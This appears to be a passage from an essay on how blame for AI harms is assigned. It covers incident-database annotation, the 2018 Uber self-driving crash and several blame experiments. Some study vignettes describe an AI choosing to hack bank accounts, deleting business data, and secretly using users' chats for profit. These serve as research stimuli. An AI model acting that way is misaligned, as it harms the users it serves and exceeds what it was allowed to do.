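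Deciding whether an AI system is linked to a harm can require a judgment about responsibility. In 2017 a driverless metro train crashed into a wall in Delhi after staff failed to apply its brakes following a maintenance check. CSET does not count this as an AI harm because it traces the crash to the staff. Someone who thought a driverless train should be able to cope with such a mistake might label it an AI harm.

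Two CSET annotators classified each incident independently, and colleagues reviewed their work, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*. They agreed most readily about deaths and less about intangible harms. In one case, a Scottish football club's automatic camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people might think this disappointed the fans, and others that it caused them or the referee real distress. The framework's summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute says that what counts as harm depends on social norms and laws, which vary around the world.

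CSET annotated nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024, with two people working independently on each, and then stopped. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* now uses a language model for part of this work, rating the database's incidents on 13 types of harm, most of them taken from CSET.

### Reports almost entirely in English

In March 2023, more than 99% of the reports in the AI Incident Database were in English. The database held roughly 2,500 reports that year, so fewer than about 25 were in the ten other languages, which included Spanish, Chinese and Hindi. CSET concludes that the database probably undercounts incidents worldwide and over-represents English-speaking countries and newsworthy harms.

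The size of the gap is hard to measure. In CSET's first set of annotations, the most common location was "global" (27 incidents), which does not show where people suffered the harm. A low count for a country could mean that AI systems fail less often there, that journalists report fewer failures, or that nobody submitted the reports.

Relying on English-language news could also affect which explanations reach the editors, because American newspapers have tended to focus more on individuals than Chinese- or Japanese-language papers have. But a record's design can counteract this tendency, as it does in the database's entry on a fatal crash.

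### A death in Arizona

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was behind the wheel to take over if necessary. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the car's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had designed the system to rely on the driver, rather than emergency braking, to avoid a collision. Vasquez was looking down towards her phone until about a second before the car hit Herzberg.

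The local police changed their account as they learned more. The day after the crash, Tempe's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault, because Herzberg had come out of the shadows and any driver would have struggled to avoid her (Jenkins, 2018). The safety board later noted that street lights had lit the road. After phone data suggested that Vasquez had been streaming a television show, the police called the crash "entirely avoidable", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 4*.

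Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber with a crime. In 2020 they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years' probation.

The safety board also named the driver first, calling her failure to monitor the road the "probable cause". But it listed contributing factors that involved the company, the pedestrian and the state.

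| Factor | Safety board | Prosecutors | Incident database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's distraction by her phone | Probable cause | Charged her | Driver in no party field |
| Uber's inadequate safety culture | Contributing factor | Did not charge the company | Uber is developer and deployer |
| Pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs | Contributing factor | No charge | Herzberg is a harmed party |
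| Arizona's insufficient oversight of vehicle testing | Contributing factor | No charge | State in no party field |

The factors concerning the driver and the pedestrian are individual explanations. Neither is fully dispositional, since the board described the two women's actions rather than their character. Uber's safety culture is an organisational explanation.

Some findings are harder to classify because they fit more than one category. The board criticised Uber for failing to guard against "automation complacency", people's tendency to pay less attention to a machine that usually works. The complacency is a situational explanation of Vasquez's lapse, and not guarding against it was an organisational failing of Uber's. Similarly, Arizona's weak oversight was both a failing of the state and part of the circumstances in which Uber tested its cars. If a form made annotators choose between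 "person", "organisation" and "situation", they could not record that a finding fits two of them.

Other facts make the driver's lapse look more like a problem Uber should have foreseen. According to *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018* (Beene and Levin, 2019), the company had cut the number of safety drivers in each car to one and had no safety division or formal safety plan. It had not programmed the software to recognise jaywalkers.

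The database's editors named only Uber as developer and deployer, although eight of the 25 news headlines in the record mention the driver or operator. Their definition of a deployer includes anyone who "operated" the system, so they could arguably have named Vasquez too. Someone who blames Uber's chief executive as the company's representative would have no field to record that.

These differences can arise without anyone making a mistake. Prosecutors decide whether they can prove a crime, while the NTSB works to prevent further accidents and states that it does not assign fault or blame. It addressed all six of its recommendations to organisations, including Uber and the state of Arizona. The prosecutors and the board are both American, so whether a driver or a company is labelled responsible can vary without any difference in culture.

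The Uber record also includes a machine-generated label that gives the main cause as "AI". The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* gives the field's options as human, AI and other. Someone who thought Uber was the main cause would have to decide whether a company counts as "human" or "other". Another machine-generated label classifies the risk as "post-deployment", although Uber was still testing the car.

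Even filling in a technical field can involve a judgment about the driver. CSET's second level of autonomy describes a system that acts independently while a human "actively observes" and can override it. Vasquez could override the car but was not watching the road. An annotator might choose this level because Vasquez's job was to supervise, or the fully autonomous level because nobody was supervising.

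### Adding a party to the story

Experiments show more clearly how blame depends on which parties are available to blame. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (March 2026), participants in Britain and the United States read that a user had asked an AI to make money and the AI had chosen to hack bank accounts. They rated each party separately from 0 to 100.

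When the researchers added a developer who had skipped safety tests, participants held the user less responsible but judged the AI much as before. They thought the developer and the AI had caused the losses to about the same degree. In another version, the user told the AI to hack the accounts, and the developer had known it was capable of doing so. Adding this developer lowered participants' ratings of the user less, perhaps because the user had clearly intended the crime.

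This is good evidence that people judge a user partly by comparison with others. It is weaker evidence about the effect of adding a name to a form, because the researchers also described the developer as doing something wrong. They also did not randomly assign participants to the versions with and without a developer. The two groups came from separate studies and had average ages of about 38 and 46.

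The researchers suggest that adding a human culprit affects only how people judge other humans. Another of their experiments doesn't fit this explanation. They kept the user's innocent request but described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The table shows the average blame.

| Party | AI described as one system | AI described as two parts |
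|---|---|---|
| User | 50 | 28 |
| Whole AI system | 74 | – |
| Language model | – | 70 |
| Tool that acted | – | 79 |

Blame for the user fell by almost half, although the story included no new person. An incident report that names both the model and the product built on it might therefore make the user look less blameworthy than one that mentions only "the AI". For PocketOS, listing Claude and Cursor separately on the form could affect how much readers blame the user.

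A different response scale can produce a different pattern. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, asked US residents about a two-member bank team whose loan decisions had been discriminatory. In one experiment, 601 participants divided responsibility between the team members on three sliders, each running from one member to the other. Observers gave a human employee 64 points out of 100 if the other member was an AI, and 55 if it was another human. People who imagined being that employee gave themselves 56 points with an AI teammate and 45 with a human one.

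The bank study did not specify which team member had made the mistake. Participants in a related experiment thought the human had more freedom to decide than the AI, which partly explained why they held the human more responsible. In the hacking story, by contrast, participants knew the AI had chosen the illegal method, and they blamed the AI more than the user.

The sliders didn't let people assign responsibility to the bank or the AI's supplier. If the same sliders had been used for the Arizona crash, people could have assigned responsibility only to Vasquez and the car. Those who doubted that a car can be responsible would have had to assign more responsibility to the driver, even if they mainly blamed Uber. The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who bears too much of the responsibility for an automated system's failure.

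### Removing the AI

Courts face the opposite problem, because people may want to blame an AI that the law does not let them hold liable. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, from November 2026, tested what happens to that blame. The researchers gave each of 199 Americans two of four cases, which included a fake kidnapping and an AI deleting business data. Acting as jurors, they divided 100% of the fault between the victim, the company that deployed the AI, its user and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it.

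About 36% of the jurors gave the AI some fault in at least one case. People reassigned that fault differently, including three jurors who had given identical first answers.

| Answer | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second answer, juror A | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second answer, juror B | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Second answer, juror C | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

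Juror A moved all of the AI's share of fault to the deployer. Juror B divided it among the other parties in proportion to their existing shares. Juror C moved all of it, plus part of the deployer's share, to the victim and user.

In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%), jurors then gave the victim or user more fault, which could have gone to the deployer instead. Much of this was rescaling like juror B's, which is hard to avoid when shares must add up to 100%. Only 26 of the 95 answers that could be tested for rescaling (27%) gave the victim or user more fault than rescaling would. No group answered twice with the AI still on the list, so some jurors may have changed their minds for other reasons.

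The changes can cost a victim money because, under a common American rule called comparative negligence, victims lose a share of their damages equal to their share of the fault. For a loss of $100,000, juror A's second answer would leave the victim with $90,000 and juror C's with $75,000. Some American rules give victims nothing if they bear any fault, or if they bear half of it. When the researchers explained such rules, jurors rarely moved a party's fault across the threshold, and the few who did gave other reasons.

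The jurors' answers partly fit the path model of blame, which predicted the ranking of the parties by fault better than the size of their shares. When a juror thought that one party had a stronger combination of duty and ability to prevent the harm than another, the juror assigned that party at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons. But when a juror described two parties in the same way, their shares were within ten points of each other only 37% of the time.

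A record without an "AI" option might also lose useful information. Killoran and Park (2026) argue in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* that AI cannot be morally responsible, but that people's reasons for blaming it can help investigators. For example, complaints that nobody understands a system point to poor transparency, and complaints that nobody could overrule it point to poor human oversight. Their article is an opinion piece, and the idea still needs testing. Databases that draw mainly on English-language reports would collect such complaints from only part of the world.

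### Blame and the judgment of harm

More serious harm tends to increase blame, but not equally for every party. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, asked 406 US residents about a hospital whose AI gave a woman with heart attack symptoms low priority. In some versions she saw a doctor after eight hours, and in others she died before receiving proper care. Her death raised blame most for the hospital and only a little for the developer and the AI. It did not change how strongly people thought each party was obliged to ensure a correct decision.

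An earlier experiment with 209 US residents involved an AI that rejected a job applicant. When the AI said it had rejected her because she was a woman, participants blamed its developer and the hiring company more, but did not blame the AI more. Across the team's three studies, how much people blamed the AI depended mainly on whether they thought a machine could sensibly be blamed. In both experiments, participants who mentioned the developer or user when explaining their answers blamed the AI less. Thinking about those parties may have led them to blame the AI less, or they may have mentioned them to justify a decision they had already made.

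Blame may also affect whether people consider an AI's behaviour bad. Banks (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, interviewed 28 English speakers and showed them seven invented conversations in which an AI behaved badly. The paper does not state where the participants lived. In every scenario, some participants faulted the human user, often for not understanding the AI's limits or not leaving the conversation. Many who found the user careless or foolish had mixed views of the AI's behaviour, and some found it funny.

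In one conversation, the AI revealed that it had long been using a user's chats to improve itself and increase profits. Only six participants called this bad, while 15 had mixed feelings, and some said the user should have known better. In another, the AI gave absurd advice about writing a paper. Twenty-five participants called that bad, and participants blamed the user and programmer less than in any other scenario.

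The pattern fits the idea that blaming a person makes an AI's behaviour seem less bad, but the conversations also differed in many other ways. Banks analysed the interviews alone, and "bad behaviour" is not quite the same as harm. Some of STAR's annotators similarly excused a chatbot because an attacker had provoked it. If journalists and editors do the same, a failure they can blame on a careless user may never enter an incident database.
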